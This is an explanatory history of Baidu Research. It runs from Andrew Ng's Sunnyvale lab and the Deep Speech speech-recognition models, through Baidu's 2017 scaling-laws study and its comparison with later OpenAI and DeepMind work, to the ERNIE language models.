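# Who has led Baidu Research, from Andrew Ng's Silicon Valley AI Lab to the ERNIE models

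## The Silicon Valley AI Lab under Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, and how Deep Speech worked

Baidu Research is the research organisation of Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, co-founded the company in 2000. By 2014 it was profitable but under pressure. *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (MIT Technology Review, 2014) reported that Baidu's share of desktop searches in China had dropped from 80% to 75% in a year, that it had a reputation for copying American products, and that it hoped to earn half its revenue abroad by 2020. On 16 May 2014 Baidu opened a research and development centre in Sunnyvale, California, and named Andrew Ng chief scientist and head of Baidu Research (Baidu, 2014).

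Ng taught machine learning at Stanford and had helped set up Google Brain, a 2011 project in which a large neural network learned to pick out cats and faces from 10 million YouTube images without human labels. Li publicly attributed the hire to the growing role of AI, but recruitment was probably just as important, because Ng's reputation could attract a wider range of candidates. The San Jose Mercury News reported in *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) that Google and Facebook were buying small companies and hiring professors to get people with AI skills. Baidu already had a small lab in Silicon Valley, but Yong Liu, a former manager there, told MIT Technology Review that all of its 30 or so senior engineers and scientists were Chinese.

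Ng took charge of three labs, and Baidu Research (2014) listed their heads that December: Adam Coates at the Silicon Valley AI Lab in Sunnyvale, Kai Yu at the Institute of Deep Learning in Beijing, and Tong Zhang at the Big Data Lab, also in Beijing. Yu, a friend of Ng's, had urged him to join Baidu. In November 2012, Baidu had put his group's deep learning (neural networks with many layers) into voice search, and recognition errors fell by a quarter. Synced's *Interview with Andrew Ng* (2017) lists Yu as the institute's director and Robin Li as its president.

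Ng was responsible for Baidu's whole AI staff, which The Edge Malaysia (2017) put at 1,300 people across Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Sunnyvale. Coates ran the much smaller Silicon Valley AI Lab, which built Deep Speech. Ng wanted 70 researchers and engineers at the lab by the end of 2015, and Tech in Asia's *Making ‘Her’ a reality* (2017) reported about 50 employees there in early 2017.

### Coates and the choice of speech

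Coates had worked with Ng since he was a student at Stanford, first on model helicopters that learned aerobatics from recordings of human pilots. He later specialised in computing power. In 2013 he led a Stanford team that reproduced the Google Brain experiment on graphics processors, which were designed for video games and do many multiplications at once. Google had used 1,000 machines, but Coates told Kruse (2017), in *Adam Coates, Director of Baidu Silicon Valley AI Lab*, that his team needed three, with 12 graphics processors in total.

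On the lab's opening day, according to The Edge Malaysia, Coates and Ng listed possible projects on a whiteboard and settled on speech recognition. But the first plans Coates stated publicly, in an interview days later with Simonite (2014), *Three Questions with the Man Leading Baidu’s New AI Effort*, were for software that learns without labelled examples, not for speech. He also acknowledged the limits of size, saying that his Stanford team had trained a much larger network than Google's but had not necessarily got a better cat detector. The speech system he and Ng went on to build learned from thousands of hours of labelled recordings.

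Coates told Simonite (2015), in *35 Innovators Under 35*, that the lab aimed to create technology with an impact on at least 100 million people. He said it started with speech because many people in China would first use the internet through a phone and needed an easy way to use it. He told Tech in Asia that the standard was a product "where you trust speech recognition the same way you trust a person". He recalled to Y Combinator (2017) that he had thought speech recognition might be held back by a lack of scale rather than a lack of ideas, and might need more data, more computing and a bigger network.

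### From sound to letters

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the results to the next layer. The weights start out more or less random, and training sets them. For speech, the computer runs a recorded sentence through the network, compares the output with the correct transcript, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with millions of recordings.

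Researchers score transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. Coates liked to cite a case in which the software transcribed "play music by Tchaikovsky" as "play music and try cough ski". The transcript has two wrong words and two extra ones, and the correct text has four words, so the word error rate is 100% even though half the request was transcribed correctly.

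Speech recognisers of the time were chains of separately designed stages. Experts split a language into its basic sounds, built one model to detect those sounds and another to map them onto words, and tuned each part by hand. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) replaced most of the chain with end-to-end speech recognition, in which one neural network learns to turn audio directly into text.

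The input is a spectrogram, a table of how much power the sound has in each frequency band, with a new column (a "frame") every 10 milliseconds. Five hidden layers follow, so named because they sit between input and output. The first looks at one frame together with up to nine neighbours on each side, and the second and third process each position separately. All of them compute

g(W × input + b)

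where W and b are the trainable weights and g turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 20 into 20.

The fourth layer is recurrent, which means that its result at one moment feeds into its calculation for the next. It makes one pass from the start of the recording to the end and another in reverse, and adds the results, so the output at each moment can depend on what came before and after. The fifth layer processes that sum. The network then outputs, at each time step, a probability for each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, space, apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no letter. Hannun and colleagues deliberately kept the design simple because they judged that more elaborate recurrent layers with a built-in memory, which already existed, would slow training too much.

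There remains a problem of timing. A transcript gives the letters of "cat" but does not mark which hundredths of a second belong to the "c", and marking that by hand for thousands of hours is out of the question. Deep Speech relies on a method that Alex Graves and three colleagues published in 2006, connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. It reads the network's output, one symbol per time step, by a simple rule: merge repeated symbols, then delete the blanks. Take seven steps with the output `cc_aa_t`, where the underscore is the blank. Merging repeats gives `c_a_t`, and deleting blanks gives `cat`. (A blank also keeps true double letters apart, as in `hel_lo`.)

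Many other outputs collapse to the same word. For "cat" over seven steps there are 210 of them, including `caaaatt` and `___c_at`. CTC accepts them all. It multiplies the probabilities along each one, adds up the 210 products, and takes the negative logarithm of the total as the "loss", the number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log Σ (over alignments) Π (over time steps) p(symbol)

As a smaller example, suppose there are two steps, the correct text is "a", and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and blank (`_`) a probability of 0.4 at each step. The valid outputs are `aa`, `a_` and `_a`, with probabilities 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24. They sum to 0.84, and the loss is about 0.17. Training pushes the total towards 1 without specifying which steps should produce "a".

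The letters that come out are often right and otherwise tend to be misspelt in ways that sound right. One example from Hannun and colleagues is "what is the weather like in bostin right now". A second component corrects these. It is a language model, a table of how likely short runs of words are, built from 220 million phrases of web text; the speech data, by comparison, ran to about 3 million utterances. A search program looks for the text c that scores highest on

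Q(c) = log P(c | audio) + α log P(c in the language model) + β × (number of words in c)

where α and β set how much weight the spelling evidence and the length get against the sound. "Bostin" fits the audio well enough, but it is rare in written English, and "boston" wins.

### Splitting the work and adding the noise

The principles behind this were already known, but the Sunnyvale lab developed two pieces of engineering that let it train such a network on far more speech than usual.

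The first was to spread training over several graphics processors. The easy way gives each processor its own batch of recordings and combines the corrections afterwards. Beyond two or four processors the gains shrink, because bigger batches do not make the network learn proportionally faster. So Hannun and colleagues also cut each recording in half by time. One processor starts the recurrent layer's forward pass on the first half while another starts the backward pass on the second. At the midpoint they exchange results and swap roles. With these methods the system could process 2,300 hours of telephone speech in a few hours.

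The second was to manufacture noisy speech. Baidu had recorded 9,600 people reading aloud for a total of 5,000 hours, but in quiet conditions, and transcribed recordings from noisy places such as cafeterias and moving cars are scarce. Because sound waves add together, the team could add noise to the clean recordings. The network could memorise a ten-hour loop of noise and subtract it, so they layered many short clips from public videos, leaving out those whose mix of frequencies did not resemble real background noise. They also played loud noise into some readers' headphones, because people change their voices when they talk over noise.

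The "over 100,000 hours of synthesized data" that Ng mentioned in the press release came from a little over 7,000 hours of actual speech. The largest systems trained on that speech 15 to 20 times, with new noise added on each pass. In a direct comparison on 5,000 hours of data, adding noise cut the error rate on noisy recordings from 28.7% to 22.6% and made almost no difference on clean ones.

### The 2014 results

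On the full Switchboard Hub5'00 test, a standard set of telephone conversations, Deep Speech had a word error rate of 16.0%. (Baidu's press release gives 16.5%.) The best earlier result on the full set was 18.4%, but this comparison leaves out some rival groups that had published scores only for the easier part of the test.

The same table also shows how results changed with more training data. With 300 hours of speech, Deep Speech had an error rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.5% for a conventional system trained on Switchboard. With 2,300 hours, its error rate fell to 16.0%. Another conventional system, from the same group as the first, had an error rate of 19.9% after training on 2,000 hours. The comparison is loose, because the better Deep Speech result averages four somewhat larger networks, but it is consistent with Coates's guess about scale, since Deep Speech improved much more with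 additional data.

The lab created its own test of noisy speech, with ten speakers in settings such as a crowded cafeteria and a car in the rain. Deep Speech got 19.1% of words wrong, compared with 30.5% for Google's system, the best commercial one. On clean speech, both got about 6.6% wrong. Baidu chose the noisy conditions, and the noisy score is based on only 82 short recordings because the team excluded any for which a system returned no answer. The table below shows a later, harsher test that makes the 19.1% result look fragile.

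### Deep Speech 2

A year later, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) described a much larger successor in *Deep Speech 2*. The best English model has 11 layers, seven of them recurrent, and 100 million weights. The team trained it on 11,940 hours of English speech, part of which came from long recordings with unreliable transcripts. They used an existing CTC network to align these transcripts with the audio, then cut the recordings into pieces of about seven seconds. A filter discarded the bad matches, which reduced the error in the remaining transcripts from 17% to 5%.

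Deep networks of this kind are hard to train, but two techniques helped. The first, batch normalisation, rescales the signals inside the network so that no layer receives wildly varying inputs. It cut the error of a nine-layer network from 10.8% to 9.5%. The second was to present the recordings from shortest to longest on the first pass through the training data, because long recordings tend to destabilise an untrained network.

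Training ran seven times faster than with the previous system. A model that would have taken three to six weeks on one graphics processor took three to five days on 8 or 16. The lab had written its own code for passing results between processors and for computing the CTC loss, and it released the CTC code publicly as Warp-CTC. The speed mattered mainly because it let the researchers try more ideas.

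The system needed little redesign for Mandarin. The output layer grew to about 6,000 characters, and the language model worked on characters because written Chinese does not separate words. The network learned what it needed from 9,400 hours of Baidu's recordings, without a pronunciation dictionary or a description of the tones.

A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper in 2016, thought it offered "very little in terms of novelty" and asked why a system with a separate language model should count as end-to-end. The second complaint is a strong one, because in one of the team's own experiments the language model cut the English error rate by over a third, from 14.9% to 9.5%. The first is also fair, but it probably wouldn't have troubled Coates, who was betting that known ideas would work at a large enough scale.

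Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, is listed first among the 34 authors. According to a footnote, the order is alphabetical, so his position is not evidence that he led the work. In the 2014 paper, whose contact author was Awni Hannun, Amodei appears only in the acknowledgements.

### Against human transcribers

Amodei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the same English test recordings. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the better transcript counted. They could replay the clip as often as they liked. The figures are word error rates in per cent, and lower is better.

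| Test | Deep Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read news, 1992 set | 4.94 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Read news, 1993 set | 6.94 | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| Audiobooks, "clean" set | 7.89 | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, "other" set | 21.74 | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 15.01 | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish and other Commonwealth accents | 28.46 | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| European accents | 31.20 | 17.55 | 12.76 |
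| Indian accents | 45.35 | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Noise-free control for the noise tests | 6.30 | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Real background noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Simulated background noise | 80.27 | 45.05 | 31.33 |

Deep Speech 2 made fewer errors than the human transcribers on three of the four read-speech tests. It made more on all four groups of accents, though the gap for Indian speakers is too small to mean much. That gap may be small because most of the transcribers were in the United States, rather than because the software handled Indian accents well. On speech recorded in real noise, the system made almost twice as many errors as people did. The first Deep Speech, which a year earlier had beaten every commercial rival on Baidu's own noisy recordings, got about two in three words wrong on the same real-noise test.

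In the best-known comparison with human transcribers, on 100 short Mandarin voice queries, Deep Speech 2 had a character error rate of 3.7%, and a panel of five people working together had 4.0%. The sample is so small that if the queries averaged ten characters each, the difference would be three characters. The gap was wider in a second test on 250 queries, where the system had an error rate of 5.7% and a single person had 9.7%. In 2017 Coates told Y Combinator that the Mandarin engine was "superhuman" for short queries, but added that current systems struggled with distant voices and with people talking over each other. The second test is better support for his "superhuman" claim than the first, though it used only one transcriber.

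These scores are historical and come from research models that were never deployed to phone users. Those models processed each recording both forwards and backwards, so they could not start until the speaker had finished. For live use, the team built a forward-only Mandarin version that looks just a few steps ahead, and grouped requests from many users so that a graphics processor could handle them together. The character error rate rose from 5.8% to 6.1%. The typical delay after the end of a sentence was 44 milliseconds with ten users speaking at once.

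Baidu released TalkType, a phone keyboard built around speech input, in July 2016, and later used the technology in its voice assistant. The technology still struggled with rare names, and Coates told Tech in Asia that collecting enough audio to cover the world's proper names might cost too much. Amodei and colleagues had found that each tenfold increase in training speech cut the error by about 40%, a good return only while recordings are cheap. By May 2017, Coates told Kruse that the problem of how to move away from labelled data kept him up at night.

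## The 2017 measurement of how error falls as training data grows

Part of the Deep Speech 2 paper examined how much a network improves with more training examples, a question Baidu later studied on a much larger scale. Amodei and colleagues trained one design, with 68 million weights, on random samples of their English speech data and tested it on two internal sets of recordings. The figures are word error rates in per cent.

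| Hours of training speech | Regular recordings | Noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

On the regular recordings, increasing the training data from 120 to 1,200 hours cut the error by 53%, and increasing it from 1,200 to 12,000 cut it by 39%. The team's rule of thumb, a cut of about 40% for each tenfold increase in data, fits the second step but understates the first. Amodei and colleagues also described the fall as a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. A power law would have given the same percentage both times, so this curve was flattening, probably because the network stayed the same size throughout. When the team trained two similar networks on the full data, the one with 100 million weights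 had an error of 7.73% and the one with 70 million had an error of 8.44%.

Amodei, who joined Baidu in late 2014, recalls noticing the pattern as a newcomer when he wondered what would happen if the speech networks were bigger and had more data. They kept getting better, but "I didn't measure things precisely in those days", he says ten years later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He suspected at first that the pattern was specific to speech recognition. He says the results of GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, persuaded him that language would behave the same way.

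### How the Baidu team drew the curves

In December 2017, nine people at Baidu Research, some of whom had worked on Deep Speech 2, published a test of whether the pattern held outside speech. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured learning curves for translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character), image classification and speech recognition. These curves plot a model's error on unseen data against the amount of training data.

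For each task, the team started from a network that had recently achieved the best results on a large data set. They shuffled the data and took training sets from it that roughly doubled in size, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the whole. They scored all the models on one set of examples that none had trained on. On the smallest training set, they tried many versions of the network, with different numbers of layers and units, and kept the best. They used its size as a starting guess for the next training set, where they searched again, often varying the training settings too. They also switched off most of the usual safeguards against memorising the training data, so that they could see when a network was big enough to memorise it.

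The experiments took about 50 years of graphics-processor time, and the longest single runs lasted six weeks. The total was so high because each step required a search for a new best network. Without that search, the curves would have been misleading. A version of Deep Speech 2 with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million weights at around 860 hours, so a curve drawn from either would have suggested that more data had stopped helping.

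### The exponents

The best results on each task followed the formula

error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training examples, α sets the height of the curve, and β is the scaling exponent, the number that says how fast error falls as data grows. It is negative, and further below zero means faster. If both axes of the graph are logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line with slope β.

To halve the error, the data must grow by a factor k such that k^β = ½, so k = 2^(−1/β). The last column of the table gives k for the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured.

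| Task | Measure of error | Scaling exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | First guess wrong ("top-1") | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation | Wrong words or word pieces | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Character language model | Cross-entropy | about −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Word language model | Cross-entropy | −0.0656 | 39,000 times |

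Part of the large gap between speech and word prediction comes from how error is measured. Word prediction is scored by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Halving cross-entropy from 4 to 2 raises the typical probability from about 2% to about 14%, a much bigger improvement than "halving" suggests. The choice of measure also matters within a single task. For images, the exponent was −0.309 if the first guess had to be right and −0.488 if any of five guesses could be.

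The factor of 39,000 is also an extrapolation. The largest training set for the word models was 40% of the Billion Word Dataset, so halving the error would take around 16 trillion words, far more than the team tested. Because the exponent is so small, slight changes to it change the factor a lot. Hestness and colleagues report that two quite different networks shared the exponent −0.0656 to within 1%, but a summary in their appendix lists one of them at −0.070, which would lower the factor to 20,000.

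Theory had predicted much steeper curves, usually with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. For example, when someone estimates how often a weighted coin lands heads by counting flips, the average error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips. Four times as many flips halve the error, so the exponent is −0.5. The curves for real tasks were far flatter, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why. Later theorists have proposed explanations. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) presents a deliberately simple model that can produce any exponent. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, was most convinced by accounts in which error falls more slowly when the data can vary in more independent ways.

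### Where the power law holds

Hestness and colleagues divided the curve into three regions. In the first, the model has so little data that it can only guess. Their image classifiers had to choose among 1,000 kinds of object, and did no better than chance with fewer than about 25 pictures of each. In the second, the power-law region, each increase in data reduces error by a predictable amount. In the third, the curve must flatten at an "irreducible" error, because some examples are mislabeled and some things are impossible to predict, such as the exact next word of a sentence. The team saw this last region only in toy problems, but could safely infer that it exists for real tasks too.

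Within the power-law region, a company can estimate, before collecting any data, how much it will need to reach a given accuracy. When the errors of their larger language models drifted above the power-law line, Hestness and colleagues searched harder for good training settings. Bigger batches and larger correction steps usually closed much of the gap. This method is slightly circular, since points off the line got more attention than points on it. But extra tuning can only uncover results that a network achieves, so it probably did not create the trend.

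The best network size also grew with the data, but more slowly. For the main word models, it grew in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.69, so ten times the data required a network about five times as large. For the same increase in data, image classifiers needed a network less than four times as large, and character models needed one six to eight times as large.

### Bigger models or more data

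Just over two years later, OpenAI published a much better-known study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). It used transformers, the design behind today's language models, and found power laws for the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and the amount of data and computing. Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu paper and a 2019 follow-up "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They also pointed out that the results conflict, since the data has to grow faster than the model in Baidu's but can grow more slowly in theirs.

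Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI company, then disagreed with OpenAI. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The table shows how much the data should grow under each rule if a language model becomes eight times larger.

| Study | What the researchers held fixed | What they looked for | Extra data for a model 8 times larger |
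|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | Amount of data | Best model size | 20 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, overfitting rule | Model size | Enough data to avoid a penalty | 5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, computing rule | Computing budget | Best split between size and data | 2 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Computing budget | Best split between size and data | 8 times |

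The 20 and the 5 are answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other. With Baidu's safeguards off, a network could be too large for its data, and each training set had a best network size. Kaplan and colleagues stopped training as soon as the error on unseen text stopped falling, and randomly disabled parts of the network as it learned, which discourages memorising. They expected a larger model always to do better under those conditions, which left no best size to find, so they asked what was the least data a model needed. The Baidu models were also recurrent networks, not transformers. Neither rule accounts for the cost of training.

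The 2 and the 8 answer the same question, and the later study is right. Correction steps normally shrink as training nears its planned end. Kaplan and colleagues used one planned length for all their models, and a score taken partway through a long run is worse than that of a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the plan to the length of each run and included much larger models. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It clearly beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same amount of computing. Equal growth in parameters and tokens is still only a guide. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, mentions later research in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

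Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula for model size and data together:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here "loss" is cross-entropy, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part that no model can remove. Villalobos credits Rosenfeld and colleagues with constructing this form first, shortly after the Baidu work. With the fitted values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34, b = 0.28), the formula gives

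Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its error a little, but the extra data lowers it more. Baidu's curves could not have shown whether that trade-off was worthwhile, because they had no term for the amount of computation. The large value of E is also a reason to doubt the 39,000-fold extrapolation. E depends on the text and the vocabulary, so its value does not apply directly to Baidu's word models, but they must have had a minimum error of their own, and half their best error may well be below it.

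### Whether a better design steepens the curve

The most surprising claim in the Baidu paper is that better model designs lower the learning curve without making it steeper. The evidence for this was good but limited. In word prediction, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with a built-in memory, had nearly the same exponent as recurrent highway networks, which are organised quite differently. Deep Speech 2 and a rival speech design had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. Changing the training algorithm for the character models lowered the error by about 5% but barely changed the slope.

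If this were true of every design, researchers could compare new ideas on small training sets and expect the best to stay ahead on larger ones. Hestness and colleagues recommended doing so, but warned that the sets must be big enough for a model to do better than guessing. However, every language network they tested was recurrent, whereas a transformer can look back directly at all the earlier words in its window. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs matched transformers on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Their exponent for data was −0.095, so halving the loss would take about 1,500 times the data. Their curve may be steeper than the 2017 one, though the two studies used different text and vocabularies.

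Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, and measured how fast the rest fell as computing grew. The exponent was −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. The LSTM figure resembles Baidu's −0.0656 by coincidence, since Baidu's describes growth in data, not computing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. A transformer without several improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

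So Baidu's claim seems to hold for refinements within a family of designs but not for the move from recurrent networks to transformers. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might help the LSTMs.

The logic also has a gap, because transformers could have a larger exponent for computing than LSTMs but the same exponent for data. In the joint formula, the exponent for computing is ab/(a + b), which depends on how well a design uses extra parameters as well as extra data. Other results are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found steeper curves for transformers in speech, and a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues that found little difference between designs in translation.

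The practical advice is weakened more than the claim itself. A lab that compared the two designs only on small runs would have picked the better one but badly underestimated its advantage.

Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, but suggested that careful selection of the training data might make the curve steeper. According to Villalobos, Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for at least some tasks, error can fall exponentially with the amount of data, which is faster than any power law.

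### Who found scaling laws first

People who argue that China started earlier on large AI models sometimes credit Baidu with discovering scaling laws, and one article is titled *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* Baidu was clearly first on data, as its paper came out more than two years before OpenAI's. *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a review on a computer science blog that borrows the paper's title, called it "a really wonderful study" that could affect company strategies. Villalobos writes that the modern study of scaling laws "arguably started" with Baidu's paper.

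The paper's own account of earlier work shows that "discovered" is still too strong. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and Hestness and colleagues read the results as an apparent power law. From those results, Hestness and colleagues also estimated the exponent for how model size grew with data at about 0.72, close to their own figure of 0.69. The mathematician Shun-ichi Amari had derived power-law learning curves in the early 1990s.

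The paper doesn't cite some relevant earlier work. *Learning Curves* (1993), by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, proposed a way to predict how well a classifier would do on a large data set without training it on all of the data, and demonstrated it on neural networks. The term "scaling laws" also dates back to at least the 1990s, when Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, used a supercomputer to test what they called Amari's "universal asymptotic scaling laws" on small networks.

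Hestness and colleagues at Baidu added breadth by showing the same kind of curve in four fields, with modern networks, and they measured exponents that theory had failed to predict. Their work mainly lacked a law for training compute, the total number of calculations that training takes. They saw the need for one and suggested that their curves could help project how much compute a given accuracy would require, but they never wrote down the equation, as Kaplan and colleagues later did. In the Kaplan fit, loss falls with compute to the power −0.050, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%, provided the model is the right size. Their rule for choosing that size needed correcting two years later, but it addressed the decision a lab faces when it has a fixed budget and can afford to train a large model only once.

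## Departures, Wang Haifeng and the ERNIE models

Andrew Ng had left Baidu by the time the scaling paper appeared. He announced his resignation in a post on Medium on 22 March 2017. He wrote that Baidu's AI group was strong enough to do well without him, and that he saw opportunities in start-ups and research as well as in large companies. He then founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches machine learning online, and Landing AI, which began by selling AI to manufacturers.

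The lab heads left too. Kai Yu, director of the Institute of Deep Learning, left in 2015 to found Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for cars, though Synced's 2017 interview still listed him as director. His successor, Lin Yuanqing, left in late 2017 to start Aibee. Tong Zhang of the Big Data Lab moved to Tencent in March 2017 to run its AI lab. Adam Coates was still director in Sunnyvale that August, and then joined the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures.

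Two more senior executives then left. Qi Lu, formerly of Microsoft, became Baidu's president and chief operating officer in January 2017. In May 2018 Baidu announced that he would step down in July for personal and family reasons. Zhang Yaqin, a president of the company since 2014, announced his retirement in March 2019 and later founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University.

Baidu kept the Silicon Valley AI Lab when it expanded Baidu Research from three labs to five in January 2018, and Joel Hestness, first author of the scaling paper, was still speaking for the lab that September. Later papers from Sunnyvale carry the name Baidu Research USA and cover other subjects, such as live translation and mRNA vaccine design. The lab seems to have merged gradually into that wider US operation, without an announced closure.

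Its scaling researchers mostly went to American companies. Hestness joined the chip maker Cerebras. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou went to Google, where both worked on the language model T5, and Narang later moved to Meta. Gregory Diamos worked at Landing AI and then co-founded Lamini, an AI start-up. Dario Amodei had left Baidu in 2015 and went to Google and then OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. Heewoo Jun, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also joined OpenAI. In 2020 he and Amodei co-wrote an OpenAI study that extended scaling laws to images, video and mathematics.

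### Wang Haifeng's rise

Wang Haifeng, a specialist in language technology based in Beijing, took over Baidu's AI research. Wang Yuanlei (2026) traces Wang Haifeng's career in *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*, a commentary for the business outlet EqualOcean. Wang Haifeng joined Baidu in 2010 and at various times ran search, the news feed and language processing. He helped set up the Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, formed the company-wide AI group in 2017, and took on Baidu's basic technology group at the end of 2018. He became chief technology officer in 2019 and also headed Baidu Research.

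Unlike Ng, who had come from outside Baidu and built up a lab in California, Wang had spent years in the company's search business. His teams in Beijing developed the ERNIE models, the first of which drew on work in language processing rather than on the Sunnyvale lab's experiments with scale.

### How the first ERNIE learned

ERNIE first learned from unlabelled text by predicting parts of it, a long stage called pre-training. Engineers then adapted the network to particular tasks with far fewer labelled examples. This reduced the dependence on labelled data that had worried Coates in 2017.

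Google's BERT, released in 2018, had made the method popular. It hid about 15% of a text and learned to fill the gaps. The Chinese version of BERT hid single characters, which often made the task too easy. In the sentence 哈尔滨是黑龙江的省会 ("Harbin is the capital of Heilongjiang"), the first three characters spell Harbin. If only the middle one is hidden, a network can restore it from its two neighbours without learning anything about the city.

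The 2019 ERNIE hid whole names and phrases. With all three characters of "Harbin" gone, the best remaining clue is "is the capital of Heilongjiang", so the network has to learn which city that is. For each gap, training tries to reduce

loss = −Σ ln p(hidden character | visible text)

Suppose a network has learned to spell Harbin but has learned no geography. If one character is hidden, it might give the correct character a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05, which leaves almost nothing to learn. If the whole name is hidden, it might give each of the three correct characters a probability of 0.01, for a total loss of 13.8. A network that has also learned which city is the capital might give each character a probability of 0.9, for a total loss of 0.32. Hiding the whole name therefore trains the network to learn the fact as well as the spelling.

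ERNIE scored slightly higher than BERT, 78.4% to 77.2%, on a test of whether one Chinese sentence follows from another. It was about the same size as the standard BERT, with roughly 100 million parameters, and part of its training text came from Baidu's own encyclopedia, news and discussion forums.

### From ERNIE 3.0 to the chatbot

ERNIE 3.0, released in July 2021, was about 100 times larger. It had one large shared network with two smaller ones on top, one for understanding text and one for writing it. It also learned from a database of facts. The training program paired a fact, such as "Andersen – wrote – *The Nightingale*", with a sentence that expressed it, then hid either the relation in the fact or some words in the sentence. The network could use the sentence to restore the relation, or the fact to restore the words.

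In December 2021 Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, announced ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a version with 260 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. Baidu was therefore building large models well before ChatGPT appeared, though this one came more than a year after GPT-3.

The chatbot ERNIE Bot followed on 16 March 2023. Li Xinma (2026), in *百度做AI，是“赶晚集”还是长期主义？*, calls it China's first product to take on ChatGPT and says it came out a few months before most domestic rivals. Wang's teams had trained the pre-trained model further. People wrote example answers for it to imitate, and compared its answers so that it could learn which ones users preferred. The chatbot could also look up facts in Baidu's search index before it replied.

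### Mixture of experts and ERNIE 5.0

Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 on 30 June 2025, so anyone could download and run the models. Robin Li had long argued that closed models were the only viable business. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) attributes the change largely to the popularity of open models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor.

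The larger ERNIE 4.5 models use a mixture of experts. In an ordinary network, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture of experts splits some layers into many small networks, the experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token. Only the few with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is

y = Σ (over chosen experts) gᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's current list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) is the result from expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. The computer must still store all the experts, but it calculates with only a few.

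| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 2019 | about 0.1 billion | all |
| ERNIE 3.0 | July 2021 | 10 billion | all |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 billion | all |
| ERNIE 4.5, largest | June 2025 (weights) | 424 billion | 47 billion |
| ERNIE 5.0 | January 2026 | 2.4 trillion | under 72 billion |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | November 2026 | 280 billion | 14 billion |

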